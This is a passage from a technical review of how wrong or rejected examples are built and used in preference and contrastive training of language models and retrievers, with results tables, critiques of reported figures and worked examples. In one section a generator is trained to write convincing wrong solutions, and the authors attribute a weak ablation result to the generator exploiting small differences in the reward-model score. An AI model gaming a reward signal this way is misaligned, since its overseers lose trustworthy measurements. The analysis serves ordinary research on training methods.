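| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8% | 56.5% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.1% | 53.9% | 86.8% | 90.7% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 28.1% | 25.8% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 38.9% | 55.0% |

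The edited negatives were better for all three Qwen models on these tests. For Llama, they improved truthfulness but hurt mathematics. Rao and colleagues report that Llama's overall average still rose from 58.4 to 60.9, but two of the seven scores in that average come from TruthfulQA. The average of the other five fell from 62.8 to 61.0.

They also compared error types on Qwen2.5-7B, whose average score before training was 64.3. Rewriting without a specified error type raised it to 68.5, single types raised it to between 68.3 and 69.9, and the best mixture, logic errors and hallucinations, raised it to 70.7. Most of the gain was therefore possible without choosing an error type.

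The type of error chosen for a subject did not reliably improve results in that subject either. On GSM8K, training on logic errors gave 71.8% and training on correctness errors gave 69.6%, both below the untrained model's 72.5%, but training on an equal mixture of the two gave 79.8%. Variety might explain this gain, as it did for soft negatives, but differences of this size between single training runs could also change if the runs were repeated.

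Rao and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, check the negatives for logic errors. It found them in 11,249 negatives before the logic edits and in 45,815 after. If each prompt contributed one negative, it found no logic error in more than a quarter of the edited answers. Some of these may have had other faults, and others were probably false negatives.

### Errors that edits miss

Editing can only introduce kinds of error that a person or model has come up with. After RISE training, Qwen2-7B made fewer errors of the five predefined kinds on MATH, but other errors increased, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept. These other errors increased slightly more with ordinary DPO, so the edits did not cause the increase. But changing ten tokens in a correct step can hardly produce a misreading of the whole problem, such as solving for one day's food instead of a week's.

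An edited error may also be one the model would almost never make. Suppose a model writes the 56-kilogram solution one time in ten and "21 × 7 = 174" one time in a million. Halving both probabilities frees 5% of the model's probability for better solutions in the first case and 0.00005% in the second. The second negative can help only if what the model learns from it applies to more common errors.

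Having the model edit its own work only partly solves this problem, because the model writes the error when instructed to make one, while DPO calculates the probability of that error given only the question and the earlier steps. A developer can calculate the same probability before training and discard edits whose errors are very unlikely.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2026) inserted artificial errors into chains of thought and used supervised training to teach models to recognize and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple synthetic tasks, and models that noticed their own errors often repeated them. This suggests that training on inserted errors may not prepare a model to correct the errors it makes itself. The result does not contradict the gains from RISE, because this method teaches corrections instead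 of lowering the probability of errors.

### The editor's style as a shortcut

If a person or a corpus supplies the positives and a language model writes the negatives, a learner can tell them apart by style. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) for document retrieval, where a model scores documents by how well they answer a query. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with InfoNCE on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. Each query had up to 15 mined negatives (real documents that a keyword search ranked highly) and usually 3 generated ones.

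The table gives NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. CausalNeg is the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mined and generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
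| CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The model almost completely failed when it was trained with generated texts as its only negatives. Every positive was a real document and every negative was machine-written, so it could succeed in training by recognizing machine-written text. All the documents at test time were real, so that skill was useless. A shortage of ordinary irrelevant documents in training may have contributed. The mixed runs are more informative because generated texts made up only 3 of the 18 negatives and still lowered the score on three of the four datasets.

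Zhang and colleagues found that at the start of the mixed training, a generated negative had 1.34 times the InfoNCE weight of a mined one. By the end, the ratio was 0.0046, so the model had learned to reject the generated negatives but still had difficulty rejecting the mined ones. They also found that about 24% of generated negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of document. Many of these were vague background text, whereas those that clustered with real documents more often contained a specific factual error.

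They conclude that the generated negatives pull the model in the wrong direction, and report that late in training the gradients of these negatives were 1.42 times as large as those of mined negatives. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny weights. In InfoNCE, a negative's effect on the parameters is its weight times the gradient of its score. If the reported gradients include the weight, the score gradients of generated negatives would have to be roughly 300 times as large as those of mined negatives. If they leave it out, the generated negatives had little effect by then, and the harm must have occurred earlier. The lower test scores show that there was harm in either case.

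CausalNeg changes both how negatives are written and how they are used in training. A language model first lists the requirements a document must meet to answer the query. It then writes a document that breaks one requirement and meets the rest, a near miss in Winston's sense. For a query about an event in 2019, the negative might describe 2017. The model imitates the style of real documents. This reduced the share of negatives in isolated clusters from 24% to 3%.

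The training change stops the model from giving generated negatives their own range of scores. Let $p_i$ be the share of negative $i$ in a softmax over the scores of all the query's negatives, and let $G$ be the set of generated ones. The added loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{i\in G}\tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i + \left(\sum_{i\in G}p_i - \frac{|G|}{N}\right)^2
$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is $p_i$ rescaled so that the generated shares sum to 1, and $N$ is the total number of negatives. The first term is smallest when the generated negatives have equal shares. The second keeps their total share near their share of the count, which is 3/18 or about 0.17. If the model dismissed all three and their total share fell to 0.01, this term would rise to 0.025. The added loss adjusts only the representations of generated documents, so it does not directly distort those of queries or real documents.

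On TriviaQA, the model scored 56.75 with mined negatives alone, 57.11 with the original generated negatives and the added loss, and 57.61 with the better-written negatives but without the added loss. Combining the better-written negatives with the added loss raised the score to 59.02. However, when the better-written negatives were the only ones in training, the model still scored close to zero on NQ and TriviaQA.

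### Whether a different model should write the negatives

Singh, Su and Howard (2026) argue in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* that a difference in style between positives and negatives is an advantage. Their models answer questions that require combining facts from two tables. GPT-4o wrote correct chains of thought for 1,920 training questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each one to be plausible but wrong.

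One question asks for the total price of products that have a certain attribute and are in level 8 of a catalogue. Two products have the attribute, but one is in level 9. The correct solution excludes it and gives 687.59, while the negative skips the level check and adds both prices to get 1,303.81. These rewrites are more extensive than RISE's edits, and the two versions in a pair typically share just under half of their combined vocabulary.

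Singh and colleagues trained with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which removes DPO's reference model and adds a term for imitating the chosen answer. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on questions and answers | 25.0% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT on correct chains of thought | 30.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |
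| DPO on the pairs | 16.8% | 26.3% | 21.8% |
| CPO on the pairs | 41.3% | 34.3% | 33.0% |

In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues found that positives and negatives from different models consistently led to higher accuracy than positives and negatives from the same model. All three trained models did best with positives from GPT-4o and negatives from Gemini. Singh and colleagues explain that when one model writes both texts, the styles are too similar, which makes it harder for the student model to distinguish correct from incorrect logic.

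By that reasoning, using a different model to write the negatives makes them easier to tell apart from the positives, which is what Zhang and colleagues call a shortcut. A student could learn to prefer GPT-4o's style to Gemini's without checking any table. The gains in accuracy show that the student models learned more than this, but they do not show that the difference in style helped. The gains may instead have come from Gemini writing more varied or more instructive errors. Its negatives used 8,064 distinct words, compared with 5,799 in the positives, and their sequences of reasoning steps were also more varied.

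The results also depend heavily on the training method. DPO, with the same pairs and starting model as CPO, reduced Qwen3-14B's average from 30.5% to 16.8%. CPO's imitation term may therefore account for much of its success, and a run with that term and no negatives would show how much. On one test set, Qwen3-14B scored 28.2% with half of the pairs, 31.5% with three quarters and 50.0% with all of them. SFT on the correct chains of thought gave 32.0%, so training on three quarters of the pairs was no better. The sudden jump with the full set makes it risky to draw firm conclusions from single runs.

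In SeaPO, Rao and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with editors of different sizes. The trained model's average score was 66.4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter editor, 70.2 when it edited for itself, and 71.0 with a 72-billion-parameter editor. The smallest editor gave the worst result even though it was a different model from the student, so an editor's skill seems to matter more than whether it differs from the student. However, this is only a partial check, because all three editors belong to the same family and may write in similar styles.

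The two claims also concern different uses. A retriever or reward model scores text that others wrote, so relying on style directly affects its scores. A model that writes its own solutions may be harmed less, since relying on style would mainly steer it away from Gemini's phrasing. The evidence from retrieval is stronger because it includes measurements of how the model treated generated texts during training, as well as test scores.

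A developer can reduce the risk in either case by having the same editor rewrite the positives without changing their meaning. The positives and negatives then both have the editor's style, much as replacing names in MERIt made both options false about the world. This matters less for RISE, because one model writes both texts and they differ by only a few tokens.

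## Using a model's own mistakes and deliberately plausible errors

Unlike an edited solution, a sampled negative shows a mistake the model actually makes. The model's more frequent mistakes appear more often in the samples, so training concentrates on them without anyone listing the errors. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* that the most effective preference pairs contain errors the model makes reliably and confidently, provided the loss has low curvature for those pairs, meaning a small change to the model barely changes the gradient.

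However, the label on a sampled negative comes from its final answer and covers the whole solution. Suppose a model solves the kennel problem in four steps:

1. The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
2. The Bulldogs eat 3 kilograms a day.
3. Together they eat 15 + 3 = 18 kilograms a day.
4. In a week they eat 18 × 7 = 126 kilograms.

The only mistake is in step 2, which counts one Bulldog instead of two, but a penalty on the whole solution makes the model less likely to produce any of the four steps.

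The problem grows with the length of the solution. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in each of a model's failed mathematics solutions. More than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. Penalizing a whole solution with such a late first error discourages at least 50 steps that contain no error.

### The value of a step

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, look for the faulty step by measuring how each step changes the model's chance of success. For a problem $x$ and steps $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the *value* after step $i$ and the *advantage* of step $i$ are

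$$
Q_i = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_i), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}
$$

The probability is over all the ways the model might continue from step $i$. To estimate it, one samples several continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. For the 126-kilogram solution, the values might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far ends with | Value | Advantage of the last step |
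|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.6 | |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| The Bulldogs eat 3 kilograms | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 15 + 3 = 18 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 18 × 7 = 126 | 0 | 0 |

The value drops sharply at the step about the Bulldogs, but not to 0, because the model sometimes corrects for the missing dog in a later step. If the model had written 2 × 3 = 6 instead, the value might have risen to 0.9. Setlur and colleagues call a step *critical* if the solution's success depends on getting it right.

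A correct step can have a low value. In one of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49, and the task is to find the price of an apple. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the answer, $1. Adding the two equations is also valid, but it only shows that 11 apples and 9 pears cost $74, and the model may fail to solve the problem from there. The addition gets a middling value because value measures how well this particular model can continue from a step. A stronger model might do just as well after adding the equations.

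### Building pairs around critical steps

For most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a simpler procedure from *Self-Explore*. They sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem, then five continuations from each step. The first step from which no continuation succeeds is the "first pit", and the rejected text ends there. In *Self-Explore*, the chosen text is a successful continuation from the step just before the pit, so both texts share an opening.

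For the kennel solution, the shared opening would be 3 × 5 = 15. The rejected text would be the line about the Bulldogs eating 3 kilograms, and the chosen text would run from 2 × 3 = 6 to 147. DPO then neither rewards nor penalizes the correct first step, and it doesn't penalize 15 + 3 = 18, which follows from the earlier mistake.

Five continuations locate the mistake only roughly. If the value after a step is $Q$, all five fail with probability $(1-Q)^5$. With the values above, the procedure stops at the step about the Bulldogs 59% of the time and otherwise marks the next step as the mistake. On a hard problem, it can also mark a correct step as the mistake. If the model succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all five continuations fail in 77% of cases. *Self-Explore* acknowledges this by describing a pit as a step that is either incorrect or beyond the model's ability to use.

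### The link to reinforcement learning

*Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning* trains a model to imitate its own steps, but gives each step a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$, so that steps with high advantages count most. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO can reach the same optimum. Their theorem requires that the two texts in a pair share all their steps except the last, that the fine-tuned model samples both last steps, and that step $a$ is chosen over step $b$ with probability $\sigma(A_a - A_b)$. The best possible model is then

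$$
\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\; e^{A_i/\beta}
$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, which also serves as the reference model. The proof uses a known property of DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward $r$, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The theorem applies this to single steps, with the advantage as the reward.

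Suppose after 3 × 5 = 15 the model writes the correct step about the Bulldogs 75% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. If their values are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7, as in the table, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the setting for GSM8K, the weights are 1.95 and 0.14. After rescaling, the model writes the correct step 98% of the time.

The theorem describes what the pairs should achieve, but the practical procedure only approximates its conditions. The procedure uses an all-or-nothing test instead of probabilistic preferences, and the chosen text continues to the end of the solution.

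### Two-fold and eight-fold gains

To test the method, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on 8,000 to 128,000 of these problems. Both of their efficiency figures use this ordinary SFT as the baseline and measure how many times more data it would need to match another method.

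Training on the model's own correct solutions improved performance as much as doubling the data. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model, kept at most four correct and varied ones, and retrained the original model on them. They attribute the gain mainly to solutions from a similar model being easier to learn. DPO with pairs built around first pits improved performance as much as an eight-fold increase in data, so the negatives were equivalent to roughly a four-fold increase over the model's own correct solutions.

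With SFT, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems, so eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that fails 60% of MATH problems would still fail about 54%. The method also needs more computation in exchange for using fewer problems. Eight wrong solutions with four steps each require 160 continuations per problem, while the whole synthetic dataset cost only about $3,000 in OpenAI credits.

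Ordinary DPO, which contrasts a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one and ignores the critical steps, did not improve on SFT, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent a decline. Pairing the correct and wrong solutions that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but less than using first pits. Only the first-pit method raised the average value at every step. In the RISE experiments on edited solutions, DPO on sampled pairs likewise did only about as well as SFT on correct solutions alone.

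Step values can also reveal faults in solutions that reach the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 more. A model's solution includes the false step that she needs 100 × 2 = $200, but never uses it and correctly concludes that she is $5 short. Rejection sampling keeps such a solution. Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, and a model trained on the altered solutions performed worse than the SFT model. First-pit DPO on data from that model then raised accuracy by more than 6 points. In another experiment, adding pairs whose rejected steps were low-value steps from correct solutions reduced errors further at every dataset size.

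### When continuations cannot find the error

Sampled continuations are informative only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Setlur and colleagues showed one way this condition can fail by training a small GPT-2 model to find paths through graphs. Ordinary training led the model to memorize the hardest choice in each training graph. DPO from checkpoints at 60 and 200 training iterations sharply reduced test errors, but DPO from a checkpoint at 580 iterations had no effect on them. By then the model had memorized the training graphs so well that its continuations succeeded, and the memorized choice received a high value.

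The opposite problem arises when the model almost always fails. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuations from just before the first error succeeded 0.073% of the time, and those from just after it succeeded 0.071% of the time. Five continuations from either point would almost always fail, so the first-pit procedure would usually identify the opening step as the error.

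Yang and colleagues gave the model a reference solution. The model compared its failed attempt with the reference, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. Continuations from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the correct steps before the error, followed by the replacement, and afterward applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The average over four competition-level tests was 34.9%, compared with 32.0% for reinforcement learning alone. (The averages in the paper, 33.72 and 28.26, also include performance on the training problems.) The failed attempt is useful here mainly for showing where to put a correction, since the loss never includes the wrong step.

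### Rewarding a model for convincing mistakes

Sampled negatives are authentic, but many are easy to recognize. Di and colleagues therefore train a separate model, the generator, to write wrong solutions that look right, which they call plausible negative samples. The generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trains with GRPO for 200 steps, using a reward with four parts:

- **Format** is 1 if the solution passes five structural rules and a judge model finds actual derivations in it, and 0 otherwise. Without this check, the generator could produce a "wrong" answer simply by leaving out the box that should contain it.
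- **Accuracy** is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.
- **The reward-model score**, $r_{\text{rm}}$, measures how convincing the solution is. It comes from a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers limit the score to between −3.5 and 3.5, round it to one of 11 levels and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
- **The chain-of-thought score**, $r_{\text{cot}}$, comes from a judge model that gives up to 3 points each for relevant steps, a conclusion that follows from them, obedience to instructions and clean language. The total is then divided by 12.

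The parts combine as follows:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the format is right and the answer wrong}\\
0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the format and the answer are right}\\
-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}
\end{cases}
$$

A well-formatted wrong answer gets a reward of at least 1 and a correct one at most 0.5, the reverse of the usual reward. Among wrong answers, the more convincing one scores higher. In the earlier example, the plausible negative that outscored a correct solution would get 2.00 and the ordinary negative 1.54 if the judge gave both full marks.

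The trained generator then supplies the rejected answers for DPO, while the model being improved supplies the chosen ones from its own correct solutions. Di and colleagues used the same generator for three different models. The negatives are therefore no longer mistakes that the model in training made. They may also differ from the chosen answers in style, especially for Llama, since the generator is a Qwen model.

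### Results on seven benchmarks

All three models first went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives the averages that Di and colleagues report over seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| RL alone | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then SFT on wrong solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
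| RL, then DPO with sampled negatives | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with negatives from a generator trained with a judge model | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible negatives | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible negatives were the only kind that raised the average score above that of RL alone for all three models, but the gains were just 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The averages are wrong because the sum of the seven scores was divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives gains of 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points.

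The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over RL-trained models. That figure doesn't match any of the gains over RL alone, but it equals the difference between 39.89 and 37.86, the score of the 7B model after RL and SFT on wrong solutions.

The gain on the 7B model also depends heavily on one small test, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The model's score on it rose from 11.00% to 14.67%, and this 3.67-point rise equals the summed gain over all seven benchmarks. The changes on the other six sum to zero, including a 4.8-point rise on ARC and a 3.5-point fall on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

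AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests like it. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which Di and colleagues did. But if the standard deviation is 5 points per run, the difference between two ten-run averages still has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A gain of 3.67 points could easily be noise, and averaging evaluation runs does not reduce variation between training runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) points out the same weakness in AIME 2025. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) adds that some AIME 2024 problems appear in pretraining data and that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models.

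Ordinary sampled negatives did clearer harm, at least to the 3B model. Its average fell by 3.86 points, and it did worse on all seven benchmarks. On GPQA, both the 3B model and Llama dropped to 21.21%, no better than guessing among four options, so the training may have damaged how they answer questions as well as how they reason. Di and colleagues attribute the losses to negatives that were too easy to distinguish. Their DPO learning rate of $10^{-5}$ could also have contributed, since it was ten times the rate that Setlur and colleagues used, but they did not report results at a lower rate.

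### How plausible the negatives are

Di and colleagues scored each kind of solution with their reward model and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the score distributions, which is the average distance the scores would have to move for one distribution to match the other. The distance from correct solutions was 1.12 for plausible negatives and 3.70 for sampled negatives. However, the generator had been trained to get high scores from this same reward model, so a small distance was expected. A different scorer might still easily distinguish the plausible negatives from correct solutions.

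The errors also differed in type, as classified by another language model. The plausible negatives contained mostly knowledge errors, such as false facts, theorems or definitions in an otherwise coherent argument. The sampled negatives, which were the models' own mistakes, contained mostly logical errors, such as faulty inferences and false premises. Di and colleagues argue that knowledge errors are harder to spot and so teach finer distinctions. But harder negatives can be less representative of the errors that models tend to make, and learning to reject invented theorems may do little to prevent faulty inferences.

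An ablation tested the parts of the reward by applying DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without RL beforehand.

| Reward used to train the generator | Five mathematics tests | ARC and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without accuracy | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| Without format | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Without the reward-model score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| Reward-model score not rounded | 32.34 | 59.44 |

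Removing the accuracy part of the reward did more damage than any other change, because correct solutions could then end up on the rejected side. Only the full reward improved performance in mathematics. Using the reward-model score without rounding was no better than leaving it out, and Di and colleagues attribute this to the generator learning to exploit small differences in the score. The benefit of plausibility therefore depends on details of the reward. The ablation did not include ordinary sampled negatives, so it can't show whether plausible ones are better for a model that has not been trained with RL.

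### Mining near misses with a checker

A developer can also search existing solutions for convincing errors. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a checker that compares each solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of fault. It combines text embeddings, a small model that detects contradictions and a symbolic algebra program, and takes about 0.6 seconds per solution on an ordinary processor. The examples below show how each fault might look in the kennel problem.

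| Dimension | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Content | The solution calculates the price of the food. |
| Structure | It leaves out the Bulldogs. |
| Order | It uses the daily total before working it out. |
| Logic | It says there are two Bulldogs and later three. |
| Symbols | It adds 3 + 5 where it should multiply. |
| Final answer | It ends in 126. |

A solution's "wrongness" is a weighted sum of its six scores. A second score, "absurdity", covers only content, structure, order and logic. The checker selects negatives that the model wrote with high confidence and that resemble a correct solution but have clear structural or logical faults. Lu and colleagues kept roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions.

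They also weighted the pairs in the DPO loss. The raw weight is

$$
w_{\text{raw}} = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{p}{100}
$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in the solution and $p$ is its perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds surprising. Dividing by the batch average gives a relative weight $w_{\text{norm}}$, and the final weight is $1 + 0.3\,(w_{\text{norm}} - 1)$, limited to between 0.5 and 2. A pair with twice the average raw weight ends up with 1.3, and one with a raw weight of 0 gets 0.7, so the weighting is mild. It also partly works against the selection, which favours confident errors while the formula gives more weight to unconfident ones.

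The baseline was DPO on randomly chosen, equally weighted pairs, labelled by final answer alone. All three models have 1.5 billion parameters. The SFT version is the Instruct model fine-tuned on about 395,000 worked problems.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Checker-selected, weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
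| SFT version | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| SFT version | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Selected pairs beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six comparisons. This is stronger evidence than a half-point gain on a set of tests that includes AIME, because GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems and MATH has 5,000. The results are also averages over five training seeds for random pairs and three for selected ones, although Lu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between seeds. Random pairs lowered every model's MATH score, but the paper's text describes a slight improvement for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

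The experiment cannot show that harder negatives caused the gain, because the checker also chose the correct solutions, preferring ones with coherent reasoning. The weighting also changed at the same time as the selection, though the weights vary so little that the selection probably mattered more. Two more runs would help separate the effects, one with the selected pairs weighted equally and one pairing the selected correct solutions with random wrong ones.

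## When harder negatives stop helping

In several of the experiments so far, errors that look convincing worked better as negatives, but making negatives harder eventually stops helping. Some of the hardest candidate negatives turn out to be correct answers. DPO on two very similar answers can make the chosen one less likely. And if two answers are almost equally good, the model may learn little from the difference between them.

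### Correct answers among the hard negatives

Suppose a program marks 1,000 kennel solutions as wrong, but 20 of them are right, perhaps because they give the answer in grams. A developer who trains on all 1,000 has 2% false negatives. Correct solutions tend to score well with a reward model, so if the developer keeps only the 50 that score highest, 15 of the 20 might be among them, and the share of false negatives would be 30%. Any search for convincing negatives raises this share unless something else checks that the solutions are wrong.

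The ablation by Di and colleagues suggests how harmful this can be. When they dropped the requirement that the generator's answers be wrong, DPO lowered the model's mathematics average from 33.28 to 26.99. Its score fell from 75.0% to 66.4% on MATH-500 and from 83.0% to 70.2% on the ARC science questions.

The remaining rewards apparently still favoured solutions that looked sound. The easiest way to write such a solution is to solve the problem, so many of the rejected answers were probably correct, though Di and colleagues do not report how many. Dropping the requirement also changed the generator. A cleaner test would keep the original generator and replace a known share of its wrong answers with correct ones.

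### Mislabelled passages in retrieval

In document retrieval datasets, annotators usually mark only one to three relevant passages per query, and developers treat every other passage as a negative. Hard-negative mining then selects the highest-ranked unmarked passages, which are also the most likely to answer the query.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to search the hard negatives of six datasets for false negatives, which are relevant passages mislabelled as negatives, and GPT-4o to recheck what it found. In MS MARCO, the largest dataset, 326,301 of 485,823 queries (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%) had at least one false negative. The share was 33% in NQ and 6% in HotpotQA. Most of the affected queries had only one false negative, and an MS MARCO query has about 25 hard negatives, so the share of mislabelled passages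 is much smaller than the share of affected queries.

They then trained two retrieval models on the data, plus a seventh dataset they left unchanged, and compared ways of handling the false negatives. The table gives average NDCG@10 over 16 test sets.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5-base | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as negatives | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Discard every affected query | 50.6 | not reported |
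| Discard only the false negatives | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 51.8 |

Deleting the false negatives hardly changed the scores, while relabelling them as positives helped both models, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra positives rather than from removing harmful labels. Discarding every affected query removed about half of the training data but lowered E5-base's score by only 0.2 points.

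*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts hard negatives more finely. A language model, Qwen3-32B, copies out any words in each passage that help to answer the query, then ranks these extracts. A passage that ranks above the official positive becomes a positive too. *ARHN* drops passages that rank lower but still contain some of the answer, and keeps only passages with no answer as negatives. For a query about normal eye pressure, the official positive gave a range of 12 to 21, and one of the dropped negatives gave 10 to 21.

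Out of 10 hard negatives per query, the method promoted 1.6 and dropped 2.2 on average. Using both steps raised the score of E5-base from 50.8 to 52.1, compared with 51.1 for promotion alone and 51.0 for dropping alone. Dropping alone still uses the passages that outrank the positive as negatives, which may be why the two steps worked much better together.

Cleaning can also lower the score. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the method promoted 3.1 passages and dropped 3.9, and the score fell to 50.1. Even the larger models' judgments matched people's only moderately. In the two studies' separate checks, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for Qwen3-32B and 0.39 for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-4o wrongly accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* for a query asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine. The counts of false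 negatives are therefore estimates. In mathematics, a developer can at least compare final answers with a key, which identifies most correct solutions if the key is right and the program reads the answers properly.

### How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

Even with perfect labels, the DPO loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to an equally good answer, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to a much worse one.

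The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the chosen answer is a single token $y^+$ and the rejected one a single token $y^-$, the DPO gradient moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. All tokens share the same $h$, so the score of each token $z$ changes in proportion to

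$$
W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})
$$

When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. A third token's vector can then align more closely with the difference than the chosen token's does.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions and three tokens. The chosen token "No" has the vector (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (2, 0), and "Yes" has (−1, 1). "Never" is the more strongly negative word, so the chosen vector minus the rejected one, (−1, 1), points away from negation and towards "Yes". Suppose $h$ starts at (1, 3) and training moves it by this difference to (0, 4).

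| Token | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 4 | 79% | 50% |
| Never | 2 | 0 | 11% | 1% |
| Yes | 2 | 4 | 11% | 50% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has doubled, so the loss is lower, but "Yes" is now as likely as "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if the shared embedding $h$ stayed fixed and only the token vectors changed, the chosen token could not lose probability.

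The same effect occurred in real models, each trained on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

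### Measuring similarity inside the model

In longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues propose the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$
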